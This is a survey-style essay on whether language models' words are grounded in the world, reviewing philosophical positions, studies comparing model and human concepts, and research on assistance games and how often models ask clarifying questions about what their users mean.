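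Language models can meet the information condition through text, because people write about a world with which they interact. Most people's thoughts about enriched uranium are also based entirely on what others have told them. The condition about selection is harder to meet. If developers train a model only to predict the next word, then success seems to depend on the text and not on the world. But developers usually go on to train it with human feedback:

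1. The model gives several answers to a question. Asked for the capital of Australia, it might answer "Sydney" once and "Canberra" another time.
2. People rank the answers by standards that usually include truthfulness, so "Canberra" comes first.
3. A second network learns to predict such rankings.
4. Further training makes the answers that this network scores highly more likely.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training preserves internal states that carry information about Australia because those states help the model give true answers. If the model later says that Australia's capital is Sydney, then on their view it has misrepresented Australia as well as producing a less likely word.

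Step 2 of this argument is weak because raters reward what they believe to be true. If most of them thought that Sydney was the capital, the same process would select states that help the model say so. Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply that a state may have the function of representing the world even if it often gets the world wrong. But it is hard to show that its function is to track the truth rather than the raters' opinions. The case would be clearer for an agent that was rewarded in training only when software confirmed that it had deleted the correct files.

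Another objection is that the conditions are too easy to meet. In a comment on a summary of the final version of Coelho Mollo and Millière's paper, Wojciech Kryszak points out that engineers also tune ordinary industrial controllers until the controllers' internal states guide them successfully. It may be acceptable to say that a well-tuned thermostat minimally represents temperature, especially as Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that a system with grounded states understands anything. But grounding would then be a more modest achievement than it seems in the octopus argument.

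They argue more tentatively that prediction alone may sometimes be enough. For example, a model trained to predict legal moves in a board game may develop internal states that track the pieces, because tracking them improves its predictions. They also deny that cameras or bodies guarantee grounding. If a language model sends commands to a robot's separate control system, the robot's movements don't give the model's words any new reference. Some newer robot models are different because their training links what they perceive to whether their actions succeed. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that reference is the relevant kind of grounding but considers the problem unsolved.

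### Following the norms of a language

Reto Gubelmann argued in 2024 that the symbol grounding problem does not apply to language models. His argument, as Floridi and colleagues present it, draws on Wittgenstein's idea that the meaning of a word lies in its use. To know what "checkmate" means is to know when players may say it and what follows when they do. On this view, a model that has learned from human feedback to use words according to a community's norms already has meaning.

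Floridi and colleagues object that to follow norms, a speaker must not only produce acceptable sentences but also be able to give reasons for what they say and be responsible for it. If a colleague says "I removed only the old drafts" and this is false, the manager can ask for an explanation and hold the colleague to account. Training feedback changes a model's parameters, but the model does not consider whether to accept the feedback as a reason. In a 2024 case, an Air Canada chatbot told a customer about a bereavement refund policy that did not exist, and the airline, not the chatbot, was liable.

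The legal point does not settle the philosophical one. Parents may have to pay for what their young children do, but few people think the children's words are therefore meaningless. A better test might be whether a model keeps to its claims when someone asks for its reasons, and withdraws them when the reasons turn out to be bad. Gubelmann and his critics would still disagree about whether this behaviour was responsibility or an imitation of it.

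### Borrowed grounding

Floridi and colleagues argue that language models circumvent the symbol grounding problem and do not solve it. The people who wrote the training text had already connected their words to the world, and models exploit the result. The paper puts this in the language of category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes systems through objects and the relations between them. A person goes from a question to reliable texts and from there to a set of propositions, P_human. The other route goes from the same question through a prompt and a model to an output. A reader then interprets the output as another set of propositions, P_AI. The answer is sound if

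P_AI ⊆ P_human,

which means that it contains nothing that a well-informed person could not have drawn from the texts. The Air Canada chatbot's answer fails this test. So does a correct Python program from a chatbot that is supposed to answer only questions about the payments company Klarna, because the company's customer service texts contain nothing about Python.

This test checks whether an answer stays within its sources, so it cannot show whether the answer's words refer to anything. The conclusion about grounding rests on another part of the diagram, where an arrow for experience goes directly from people to the world, but no such arrow goes from models. But the paper assumes that this arrow is missing and then argues that its absence matters. Floridi and colleagues say that their formalism makes the debate more precise, in reply to the complaint that it proves nothing.

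The two sides disagree most clearly about learning from documents. Floridi and colleagues allow that a person can be connected to Paris by reading what others have written about it. But they say a model trained on the same documents learns only that people say "Paris is the capital of France", not that it is. Coelho Mollo and Millière think it doesn't matter if a model's connection to Paris depends on other people, because Luke's connection to Peano does too. Floridi and colleagues must therefore explain what the human reader adds, and they answer that it is bodily experience and responsibility for what one says.

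They apply this argument to robots as well, because they count the digital data from a robot's sensors as another representation of the world and not as experience of it. A critic could say the same of the brain, which receives only nerve signals. They could reply that people consciously experience what the signals convey, but then better sensors would not be enough to ground a robot's words. They call it contentious whether a more sophisticated connection to the world could ever ground them.

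Harnad also thinks that a language model's words have meaning only for its readers, but his test is more practical: whether the model has the starting set of directly grounded words that definitions need. In *Vector Grounding?* (2023), he replies to Coelho Mollo and Millière that a model with only text lacks this set, so it can only connect words to other words. Blind people have such a set, and they learn about colour by relating what they hear to their own experience, not by borrowing the experience of the sighted.

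Harnad would be ready to believe that a very different kind of robot meant what it said if it were autonomous and people could not tell its abilities from a human's over a lifetime. The test is demanding, but engineers could make measurable progress towards passing it. It applies less clearly to current models that take images as well as text. These models can name many things in photographs, which is part of what Harnad asks for, but they cannot pick up an apple unless developers connect them to a machine that can.

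Coelho Mollo and Millière question whether rich sensory data alone would help. They imagine a network trained on perfect recordings of everything millions of people have perceived and done. It would associate "football" with the sight of a pitch and the movement of a kick. But it would still only predict the next piece of a recording, just as a language model predicts the next word. Harnad could agree, since this network never handles anything either.

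### Armstrong's forecast

If ungrounded systems had a ceiling on their abilities, their performance would be evidence about whether they are grounded. In November 2020, Armstrong predicted that the GPT series would level off at or near the best human ability. He reasoned that a simplified model of how people write is enough to produce human-like text, and that as long as this model worked, training would not push the system to develop a deeper model of physics or people. He thought these systems' symbols were almost certainly ungrounded and would remain so.

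He thought a system would develop the deeper model only if that model worked significantly better than the simplified one, and if partial progress towards it improved results enough for training to continue in that direction. He thought the first condition might hold but the second was very unlikely. The pressures he had in mind included reinforcement learning and people ranking a system's outputs. Developers now routinely use both, so models face more varied pressures than they would from text prediction alone. But people who rank answers can reward only what they are able to judge, which may keep models close to human ability.

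Armstrong proposed to test his view by training a model on physics papers written up to 1904 and seeing whether it could come up with relativity. He would have taken success as a sign that the model understood physics in a grounded way. The test does not work on models trained on modern text, because that text already explains relativity.

Suppose a model clearly exceeded the best human ability in some field. On Armstrong's argument, an ungrounded system should have levelled off before then, so either the model had become grounded or ungrounded systems could go further than he thought. The model's ability would fit either explanation. Coelho Mollo and Millière could say that later training, which went beyond predicting text, had grounded it. Floridi and colleagues could say that borrowed grounding was more powerful than anyone expected.

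Another of Armstrong's examples shows why success is weak evidence of reference. Suppose a person feels fear and disgust together only when cold. An observer who notices this can use the combination to tell the temperature, even if the person has no concept of cold. The predictions are reliable, but the observer supplies the meaning. In the same way, the networks that communicated about random noise usually chose the right target without having a symbol for any object. Luke's case shows that reference without success is also possible, since his word refers to Peano even though Luke knows nothing true about Peano except his name.

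The table shows what might change each verdict. Several entries in the last column are inferences from the arguments, because their proponents rarely say what evidence would persuade them.

| Position | What counts as grounding | What could change its verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Bender and Koller | A link between words and what a speaker intends to communicate | Evidence that a model has such intentions |
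| Merrill and colleagues | For a system to emulate understanding, it must always know which expressions have the same value | Proof that ordinary text supplies what assertions leave out |
| Piantadosi and Hill | Relations among concepts, which give meaning without reference | Evidence that models draw very different inferences from people |
| Mandelkern and Linzen | A word's history in a speech community to which the speaker belongs | Evidence that models cannot intend, even implicitly, to use words as others do |
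| Coelho Mollo and Millière | Internal states selected because they carry information about the world | Evidence that training selects only for patterns in text or for raters' approval |
| Gubelmann | Use of words according to a community's norms | Evidence that models only imitate following norms |
| Floridi and colleagues | A speaker's own experience of the world and responsibility for what they say | A system with experience of its own, for which sensor data would not be enough |
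| Harnad | The ability to recognise and handle what a starting set of words refers to | A robot with human-level abilities over a lifetime |

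## Do AI systems form the same concepts as people?

Researchers can study whether a model's concepts match people's without first settling what the model's words refer to. Rane and colleagues call this match concept alignment. Some experiments measure it by asking people and models the same questions, and others compare the representations inside networks.

### Ratings of words

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared language models' ratings of about 4,400 English words with people's ratings from two existing databases. In one database, 829 people rated words on qualities such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine they were. In the other, 3,500 people rated how strongly they experienced what each word referred to through six senses, including touch and sensations inside the body,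 and through actions of five parts of the body. For "flower", they rated how much they experienced flowers by smell and how much by moving the torso.

The researchers gave the same instructions, with one change, to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI and to PaLM and Gemini from Google. When they asked how strongly the model experienced a word, it kept replying that it had no body, so they asked how strongly human beings experience the word. The ratings therefore measure how well a model can report people's experience.

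People disagree, as Marti and colleagues found with penguins, so a model doesn't have to match everyone. Xu and colleagues asked whether each model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with one another. The table counts the scales on which they found no evidence that the model agreed less.

| Model | Learned from images | Emotion, size, imagery and similar (7 scales) | Senses (6 scales) | Movement (5 scales) |
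|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | No | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Yes | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| PaLM | No | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | Yes | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Failing to detect a difference doesn't show that there is none. Differences were harder to detect on the bodily scales, where the researchers could compare only 105 or 196 pairs of people per scale, against 22,730 on the others. That should have made the models look better on the bodily scales, but the researchers still found more differences there.

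Agreement on single scales can also hide disagreement about how words relate to one another. "Pasta" and "roses" both score highly for smell, but people think pasta is more like noodles than roses. To compare these relations, Xu and colleagues used representational similarity analysis. They treated a word's ratings as a list of numbers, calculated the distance between each pair of words, and checked whether a model's distances rose and fell with a person's. Agreement was again highest on the scales that didn't ask about the body. The OpenAI models did worst on movement, while the Google models did about equally badly on movement and the senses. In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026), which included sarcasm and Gen Z slang, models also matched people's ratings of sentences better than the relations among the sentences.

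To test whether learning from images helped, Xu and colleagues ordered the scales by how closely people's ratings on them followed their ratings for vision. Ease of imagining a word was near the top, while taste and the torso were at the bottom. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most on the more visual scales, and this ordering accounted for about 70% of the variation in its improvement, compared with 26% for Gemini's improvement over PaLM. But the newer models differed from the older ones in more than their use of images, and the companies publish few details. GPT-4 also agreed with individual people about taste almost as well as they agreed with one another, whereas GPT-3.5 had been far behind. Pictures seem an unlikely source of that improvement, so better training in general may explain part of the gain.

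Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the poor results on movement. People may seldom write about how they move, or knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body. If people seldom write about it, more detailed text could help.

### What comes to mind

Those ratings come from 2023 models. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) is the closest to a repeat with 2026 models, though it used different words and scales. It tested 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models rated 751 nouns on 14 scales, such as colour, movement and morality, and the best model's ratings had an average correlation of 0.76 with people's. The researchers estimate that the ratings of two groups of people would correlate at about 0.89. Larger models did better, so the gap seems to be closing on this kind of task.

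The models matched people much less closely when nobody named the scales for them. In another experiment, they listed four things that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns. For "art", a person might think of a colourful painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert. The researchers sorted the answers into four categories: senses and movement, emotions and other inner states, social life, and purely verbal associations. They then measured how closely the models and people agreed on which words drew answers from each category. No model's average correlation with people exceeded 0.37, while the estimated correlation between two groups of people was 0.97. In a further experiment with different words and categories, the corresponding figures were 0.33 and 0.91. Larger models did not reliably match people more closely.

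The models gave more verbal associations and fewer emotions than people did. They also resembled one another much more than they resembled people, even though they came from different companies.

These numbers probably overstate the gap between a model and an ordinary person. The human figures compare group averages, in which individual quirks cancel out, and any one person would fall short of them too. The 293 nouns were also translated from German. Even so, the contrast between the two kinds of task is large, and the same models took part in both. Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that models can recover these aspects of a word's meaning when asked about them, but otherwise don't draw on them as people do. In two small models, they found internal features that tracked people's ratings, and strengthening a feature linked to social life made the model list more social properties.

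The experiments did not test instructions, but the same contrast would matter when an AI agent follows them. An agent might correctly answer the question "would Maria be upset to lose her draft?" but still delete the draft if nobody had asked it that question.

How well a model matches human ratings also depends on which people it is compared with. *Can GPT replace human raters?* (2025), a study of metaphors, cites an earlier finding that models match the ratings of children and of people outside Europe less well. The study itself found that models differed most from people on metaphors that call up a vivid picture.

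### The same word as scene and as speech

Tests of behaviour don't reveal how a network connects a word with a thing. To trace such a connection as it formed, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, trained small networks from scratch on transcripts of young children and their parents. The transcripts include notes on what was happening, such as "takes book from mother". The researchers gave every word two unrelated code numbers, one for the notes and one for speech, so at the start of training "book" in the notes was no more closely linked to "book" in speech than to "train" in speech. The networks were trained only to predict the next word.

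Suppose the notes say that a child asked for a new book, and the child then says "I love this". A network that has connected the two codes should expect "book" next more strongly than if the notes had mentioned a toy. Wu and colleagues measured this as

gain = log P("book" | book in the notes) − log P("book" | something else in the notes).

If the probability is 10% in the first case and 1% in the second, the gain is the natural log of 10, or about 2.3. The gain is averaged over 100 nouns, with ten contexts for each noun and 99 wrong objects for comparison.

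The gain grew steadily during training in transformers, the design behind most language models. It also grew in Mamba-2, a state-space model that updates a running internal state as it reads. But it hardly grew in one-directional LSTMs, an older design that compresses what it has read and cannot look up an earlier word by its content.

A network might do well on this test by memorising which codes often occur near each other. Early in training, how often codes occurred near each other predicted which nouns had the largest gains. Later it predicted them less well, although the gains were still growing, so the networks seem to have learned something more general.

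In the transformers, the researchers traced the connection to attention heads, components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. Certain heads in the middle of the network, mostly in the seventh and eighth of twelve layers, carried information from the "book" in the notes to the point just before the spoken word. When the researchers switched these heads off late in training, the network's surprisal (minus the log of the probability it gave the right word) rose from 4.77 to 5.62, so the typical probability it gave the right word roughly halved. Switching off the same number of other heads left surprisal at 4.76.

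"Grounding" here means that a network uses evidence of a thing in its input to predict the word for it. In the transcripts, a person had already recognised the book and written that down, so the network connected one symbol with another. Wu and colleagues accept that this experiment can be seen as a study of "symbol binding", so they repeated it with photographs instead of the notes. They used an image-processing network that had learned without any text, and found a similar but weaker effect. This version is closer to Harnad's problem, but it still tests only the prediction of words. A network could pass it and still be unable to find a book in a room, an ability that grounding in the sense of *Language Writ Large* would require.

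The experiment with notes may tell us more about office agents than about robots. An agent that tidies a folder gets a list of files from the software and has to match the words "old drafts" in the manager's message to entries in that list. If heads like these do the matching, it could fail inside the model even when the list is complete and correct.

### Learning from one child's recordings

In a 2024 paper in *Science*, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a neural network on data closer to a child's own experience. They used 61 hours of video from a head-mounted camera that one child wore from time to time between the ages of 6 and 25 months, with transcripts of what people said. The video covered about 1% of the child's waking life in that period. The data had no labels showing which object a word named. The network learned to give a video frame and an utterance similar vectors if they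 had occurred together and different vectors if they had not.

The researchers then gave the network a word and four frames, only one of which showed the kind of thing the word referred to. It chose correctly about 62% of the time, against 25% for guessing. A network trained on the same material with frames and utterances shuffled did no better than chance, so the original network must have learned from what the child saw while people were talking. The original network chose correctly only about 35% of the time when the pictures showed objects on plain backgrounds, which looked unlike anything in the child's home.

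This is fairly good evidence that a learner can pick up some common nouns from ordinary experience without special built-in knowledge of word meanings. But the network received written words, so it didn't have to find them in a stream of sound. It also never reached for anything or asked what something was called. The test used visible things such as balls and cars, and camera footage would help much less with learning an abstract word such as "superseded".

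### Do different networks become alike?

If experience of the world shapes concepts, neural networks that learn about the same world in different ways might form similar concepts. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed this in 2024 as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They argue that photographs and texts are like shadows of the same reality, so networks' representations should become more alike as the networks get better at modelling either one.

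Researchers can't test this by comparing vectors number by number. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, explain that even if someone trains the same network twice on the same data, the two vectors for "cat" will differ, because training starts from random numbers. But "cat" can still be near "kitten" and far from "truck" both times. One common test uses these relations:

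1. Take 1,000 photographs with captions. Give the photographs to a vision network and the captions to a language model.
2. For each photograph, find the ten others that the vision network represents most similarly. Do the same for its caption with the language model.
3. Count how many of the ten are the same, and average over all the photographs.

If each network has 10 nearest neighbours out of 999 candidates, two unrelated networks would share about 1% of them on average. Huh and colleagues reported scores of up to about 16% for vision and language, and left open whether this was a strong result. It is far above chance, but on average more than eight of the ten neighbours still differ.

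Another method is to look for a simple transformation, such as a rotation, that turns one network's vectors into the other's. Ramidi and Scharp also describe a study by Aho and colleagues of how much a learner can work out from relations alone. The learner had to match two new words with two new images by comparing them with words and images it had already paired. It was right about 80% of the time with 21 known pairs and about 90% with 83, compared with 50% for guessing. This gives some support to Armstrong's suggestion that a few connections to the world could make a whole network of relations informative.

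Gröger, Wen and Brbić (*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, 2026) object that larger networks can look more alike for reasons that have nothing to do with the world. Longer vectors raise many similarity scores, even for unrelated networks, unless researchers also use more examples. Because nobody knows which layers correspond, researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 10 layers each offer 100 chances of a lucky match, while networks with 24 and 40 layers offer 960.

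Their remedy is to shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to the photographs, and then repeat the whole procedure, including the search for the best layers. After many shuffles, they know what score *c* luck alone would rarely exceed. The corrected score is

(observed score − *c*) / (1 − *c*), or zero if this is negative.

If *c* is 0.20, an observed score of 0.30 becomes 0.125, and one of 0.19 becomes zero. After this correction, larger networks mostly no longer scored as more alike on measures that compare the whole arrangement of items. The networks still matched on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours are.

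*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) replies that this comparison changes two things at once. The neighbour test covers a small region and uses only which items are related, while the other measures cover the whole arrangement and use distances. The researchers therefore connected all the items in each network by the shortest possible set of links, and counted the links that two networks had in common. This measure covers the whole arrangement but ignores distances. After the same correction, more capable networks agreed more about these links. When the researchers also required the lengths of the links to match, agreement fell, and when they required a close match, agreement hardly rose with capability.

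The two papers disagree about how far the similarity extends, but both find that networks are more alike in which concepts they relate than in how closely they relate them. Two systems might both represent "delete" and "archive" as related, but one that represents them as nearly the same is more likely to delete files someone wanted to keep.

Ramidi and Scharp are more impressed by the evidence for similarity but reject the Platonic explanation. The shared structure might come from the methods that produce the vectors, from how human brains process information, or from conditions on Earth. All the data come from people, who decide what to photograph and write about. A structure of human origin would be just as useful for communication with people as one that reflected a deeper reality.

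However, networks that resemble each other do not necessarily resemble people. The two networks that communicated about random noise had almost identical representations but no concept that a person would recognise. In the experiments by Chlapanis and colleagues, the models agreed with one another about abstract words much more than they agreed with people.

### When one agent's concept can be translated into another's

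John Wentworth and David Lorell, who work on the theory of AI alignment, ask when a translation between two agents' concepts is guaranteed to exist. In *Natural Latents* (2025), they consider two agents that make the same predictions about what they will observe but may explain it differently. Each explains it with latent variables, which are quantities that the agent does not observe directly. Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of the observations. A latent variable Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

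1. Mediation: once Λ is known, X₁ provides no further information about X₂.
2. Redundancy: Λ can be worked out from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

Suppose two agents each watch 2,000 tosses of a bent coin. The first agent's variable is the coin's probability of landing heads. Once this probability is known, the first 1,000 tosses give no further information about the second 1,000, so the variable mediates between the two halves. Either half is also enough to estimate the probability to within about three percentage points, so the variable is approximately redundant. The second agent might describe the coin's shape and weight. If that description also mediates between the two halves, then by the theorem it determines the probability of heads, at least approximately.

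The proof for the exact case uses Λ for the first agent's variable and Λ′ for the second's. Because Λ is redundant, some function of X₁ gives its value, and so does some function of X₂. Because Λ′ mediates, X₁ and X₂ are independent once Λ′ is known, and so are these two functions. But the functions are also always equal, and two independent quantities can always be equal only if they are constant. So once Λ′ is known, Λ has only one possible value, which means Λ is a function of Λ′.

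Wentworth and Lorell show that if both agents' variables are natural, each can be translated into the other. They also show that more general conditions can't guarantee a translation without further assumptions, and that small violations of the naturalness conditions cause only small errors.

"Penguin" may roughly satisfy the conditions. Someone could learn what penguins are like from either half of a colony, and would then learn little more about one half by studying the other. This might help explain why people who disagree about whether penguins are heavy still pick out the same birds. "The drafts the manager wants to keep" fits the conditions much less well. If the only evidence is one remark the manager made on Monday, an agent that missed it can't recover the information from anywhere else.

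The theorem also assumes that the agents make the same predictions, which people and current models often don't. It shows that a translation exists but doesn't provide a way to find it inside a network with billions of parameters.

### Training on human judgements

Researchers can teach networks human concepts by training them on people's judgements. Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues did this for images in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (2025). They started with a large collection of judgements in which people had picked the odd one out of three pictures, and adjusted a vision network until its choices resembled people's. They then used that network to make similar choices about a much larger set of images that nobody had judged, and trained other vision networks on those choices.

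The retrained networks agreed better with new human judgements, both about fine differences between similar things and about broad divisions such as animals versus tools. They also became better at learning new categories from a few examples and at recognising objects in unfamiliar conditions. This suggests that human similarity judgements contain useful information that ordinary training misses. But the method passes on the first network's mistakes, and it teaches something like an average person's judgement, which can't capture the ten or more ways in which people think about penguins.

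Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?*, trained GPT-4o-mini on people's ratings of how strongly words relate to the senses and movement. They used representational similarity analysis to compare the model with people on English words left out of the training. Training raised the correlation from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings instead raised it to 0.58, so much of what the model learned carried over to another language. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but they also improved the model's ratings of movement.

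The model did all this without a body. Its training text may have already supplied much of the information, and the ratings may have taught it how to use the scales. But when the researchers put the human judgements into a question-and-answer format, the model's performance on the rating task hardly improved. Like the results of Chlapanis and colleagues, this suggests that a model can match people on one task without using the same knowledge on another. For example, an agent that rates "delete" and "archive" as people do might still confuse them when it tidies a folder.

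### New words for machine concepts

Training of this kind moves the machine's concepts towards people's, but the AI researcher Been Kim thinks people also need to learn some of the machine's concepts. In her talk *Alignment and Interpretability* (Kim, 2023), she compares this to explaining the Korean word *jeong*, a feeling somewhere between liking and love that grows slowly and is never romantic. Listeners have to learn something about Korean culture to understand it. She argues that machines may also have concepts that people have no words for, and that unexpected behaviour is likely to come from these.

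Kim and her colleagues looked for such concepts in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. They searched for patterns in its network that were stronger along the lines of play it chose than along those it rejected. They kept a pattern only if another network could learn it from examples and if AlphaZero's games captured it better than human games did. The first requirement eliminated 96% of the patterns.

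Grandmasters then tried to solve some positions, saw what AlphaZero would have played in them, and tried new positions that involved the same concepts. In one example, AlphaZero gave up its queen, usually valued at nine points, for a bishop and a knight, worth six together, to gain a lasting advantage in position. All the players did better on the new positions, some considerably, although they received no explanation in words. Practice may account for part of the improvement, since the study compared the same players before and after. The players also failed to learn some of the concepts.

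The researchers could tell whether a strange chess idea was a good one because chess has clear winners, but most uses of language lack such a test. John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Kim argued in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) that people and machines need new words that both can use. Their method adds one new word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only that word's vector, using examples of the concept it names. In one demonstration, the new word controlled the length of the model's answers.

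In a later paper, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Kim and colleagues trained new words for concepts such as flattery and incorrect answers, and asked the model what the words meant. To check a definition, they put it into a prompt in place of the new word and saw whether it had the same effect. This is a better test than judging whether the definition sounds right. But people already have words for length, flattery and mistakes, so these experiments show that the method works but have not yet given people a concept they lacked.

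Some definitions passed the test even though they made little sense to a human reader. They contained what the researchers call machine-only synonyms, ordinary English words that affect the model as the new word does but seem unrelated to it in meaning. A person could know every word in such a definition and still be wrong about what the model would do.

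## Do AI systems check what their principals mean?

If an agent's concepts differ from its principal's, the agent can still avoid most of the harm by checking its interpretation with the principal before it acts. A manager's AI agent might think "clear out the old drafts" means deleting them permanently when the manager wants them archived, and one short question would reveal the misunderstanding. But answering questions takes time, and if the agent asks twenty, the manager could tidy the folder just as easily without it.

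### When is a question worth asking?

Suppose the agent thinks there is a 0.9 probability that the manager wants the drafts deleted for good. Deleting them wrongly would cost 100, in whatever units we use for the manager's trouble, and a question costs 2. If the agent deletes the drafts without asking, its expected loss is

(1 − 0.9) × 100 = 10.

Asking costs only 2, so the agent should ask, although its guess is probably right. In general, if *p* is the probability of the likelier reading, L the cost of a wrong action and *q* the cost of a question, the agent should ask when

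(1 − *p*) × L > *q*.

With these numbers, the agent should ask whenever *p* is below 0.98. An overconfident agent that puts *p* at 0.99 expects to lose 1 by deleting the drafts, so it deletes them. If managers who say this want deletion only nine times out of ten, that agent loses 10 on average, when it could have lost 2 by asking.

Most real decisions are less simple. The rule assumes that the answer makes the manager's meaning clear. If it did so only half of the time, the expected loss from asking would be 2 plus half of 10, or 7, which is still less than 10. The agent may also have other options. It could archive the drafts without asking, and if the manager wanted them deleted, the loss from having to finish the job later might be 1. The expected loss from archiving is then 0.9, lower than from deleting or asking. If the drafts contain personal data that the company has to erase, the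 loss from leaving them in the archive might be 50 instead of 1, and the agent should ask.

The agent also can't make this calculation unless it has considered the other reading, that "clear out" could mean "archive".

### Assistance games

The probability of 0.9 has to come from somewhere. In an assistance game, the agent gets it by watching what its principal does. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, defines such a game for a human and a robot who act in the same world and receive the same reward,

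*r*(*s*, *a*, *b*; θ),

where *s* is the state of the world, *a* is the human's action, *b* is the robot's action and θ stands for what the human wants. Only the human knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ, and the human knows these probabilities too. Because both receive the same reward, the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, without anyone programming these in as separate goals.

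For the drafts, θ is either "delete" or "archive", and the manager's action is to give the instruction. Suppose the agent at first considers both equally likely. It believes that a manager who wants deletion says "clear out" 90% of the time, while one who wants archiving says it 10% of the time and otherwise says "archive". Then

P(delete | "clear out") = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9.

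If the manager actually says "clear out" equally often for both, the correct probability is 0.5. An agent that assumed the manager spoke very precisely, using 99% and 1% instead of 90% and 10%, would get 0.99 and not ask. So an agent can be too confident about what an instruction means because it is wrong about how its principal talks.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains that this dependence also makes the games hard to solve. What the robot should believe after the human acts depends on everything the human might have done instead, and the human's best action depends on what the robot believes. For example, a manager who thinks the agent may confuse two kinds of draft will name the folder, and an agent that expects this will infer something when the manager doesn't name it. Researchers have to find the two strategies together, and an office agent's principal could want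 far more than two things.

Agents may also have several principals. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) points out that results from voting theory then apply, and that people may act strategically. Maria might call all her old versions essential so that the agent keeps the few she cares about. Fickinger and colleagues study a game in which people first show their preferences by choosing among options, and ask how far having to choose a worse option discourages people from misleading the robot.

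Developers don't usually train language models by solving assistance games. Whether models ask at the right times is therefore something researchers have to measure.

### How often do models check?

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, took 100 conversations from each of three collections, in which people gave emotional support, taught English, or tried to persuade someone to donate to charity. For each message from the supporter, teacher or persuader, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 the conversation up to that point and had it write a replacement. GPT-4 then labelled both the human and GPT-3.5 messages as follow-up questions, acknowledgements such as "I see", clarifying questions, or none of these.

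| Conversations | Follow-up questions (people / GPT-3.5) | Acknowledgements (people / GPT-3.5) | Clarifying questions (people / GPT-3.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 27.9% / 10.8% | 12.9% / 1.1% | 3.1% / 0% |
| English lessons | 12.0% / 11.6% | 16.6% / 5.7% | 3.8% / 0.6% |
| Persuasion | 8.2% / 1.7% | 6.1% / 1.8% | 0.3% / 0% |

On average, the model's messages were 77.5% less likely than people's to contain one of these acts. The counting method probably explains part of the gap in acknowledgements, since a message counted as an acknowledgement only if it did nothing else, and chatbots seldom send a message that just says "I see". The people didn't often ask for clarification, and the model almost never did.

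The researchers also checked whether the model asked at the same points as the person had, using a scale on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The model's agreement with people averaged 0.11 for follow-up questions and acknowledgements, and almost exactly 0 for clarifying questions. Agreement between two people was only about 0.38 in the emotional support conversations, so there is often no single right moment to ask.

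Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, compared two collections of real chats between people and OpenAI's models, WildChat and Bing Chat, with MultiWOZ, a collection in which a person plays the assistant. Users of the chatbots asked for clarification in 6% of their messages and the models in 2%, so they conclude that models are a third as likely as humans to ask for clarification. But users and assistants have different jobs in a conversation, and the people who played the assistant in MultiWOZ also asked for clarification in only 2% of their messages.

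Other differences are harder to explain this way. Chatbot users asked follow-up questions 15.6 times as often as the chatbots did, while users in MultiWOZ asked them 1.7 times as often as the human assistants did. The chatbots gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their messages, compared with 5% for the human assistants. Chatbot users also had to correct or rephrase much more often than people talking to a human assistant. However, the tasks in the collections differ, so some of this may come from what people wanted rather than who was helping them.

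In WildChat, users were also more likely to correct or rephrase something if they had done so in their previous message (30%, compared with 12% at the start). This may be because one misunderstanding leads to the next, or because some requests are hard.

Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues then built a test called RIFTS from 1,740 opening requests. For some, such as a pasted piece of code with no question, the model should ask for clarification, and for others it should ask a follow-up question or just answer. Models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chose the right response about 23% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. They answered without asking in 96% of the cases that called for no question, but asked the right kind of question in only about 2% of the others.

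The test partly reflects how the researchers decided what each request needed. They trained a network to predict how the user would continue, and chose requests where its predictions were confident and correct. One request labeled as needing clarification is "What causes tailbone pain?" Many people would be content with a list of common causes and would find it odd if the model asked a question first.

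### Instructions that arrive in pieces

People often work out what they want as they go along, and tell an assistant a bit at a time. To test how models handle this, Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split 600 complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per message. In one instruction, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. Since 8 melt each hour, he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. A model given only the 20 and the 60 may answer "three hours" before the user mentions the melting.

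The researchers tested 15 models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in more than 200,000 simulated conversations about six kinds of task. Performance was on average 39% lower when the instruction was spread over several messages than when models got it all at once. Splitting the instruction had removed little information, since models that received all the pieces as a list in one message kept 95% of their performance on average.

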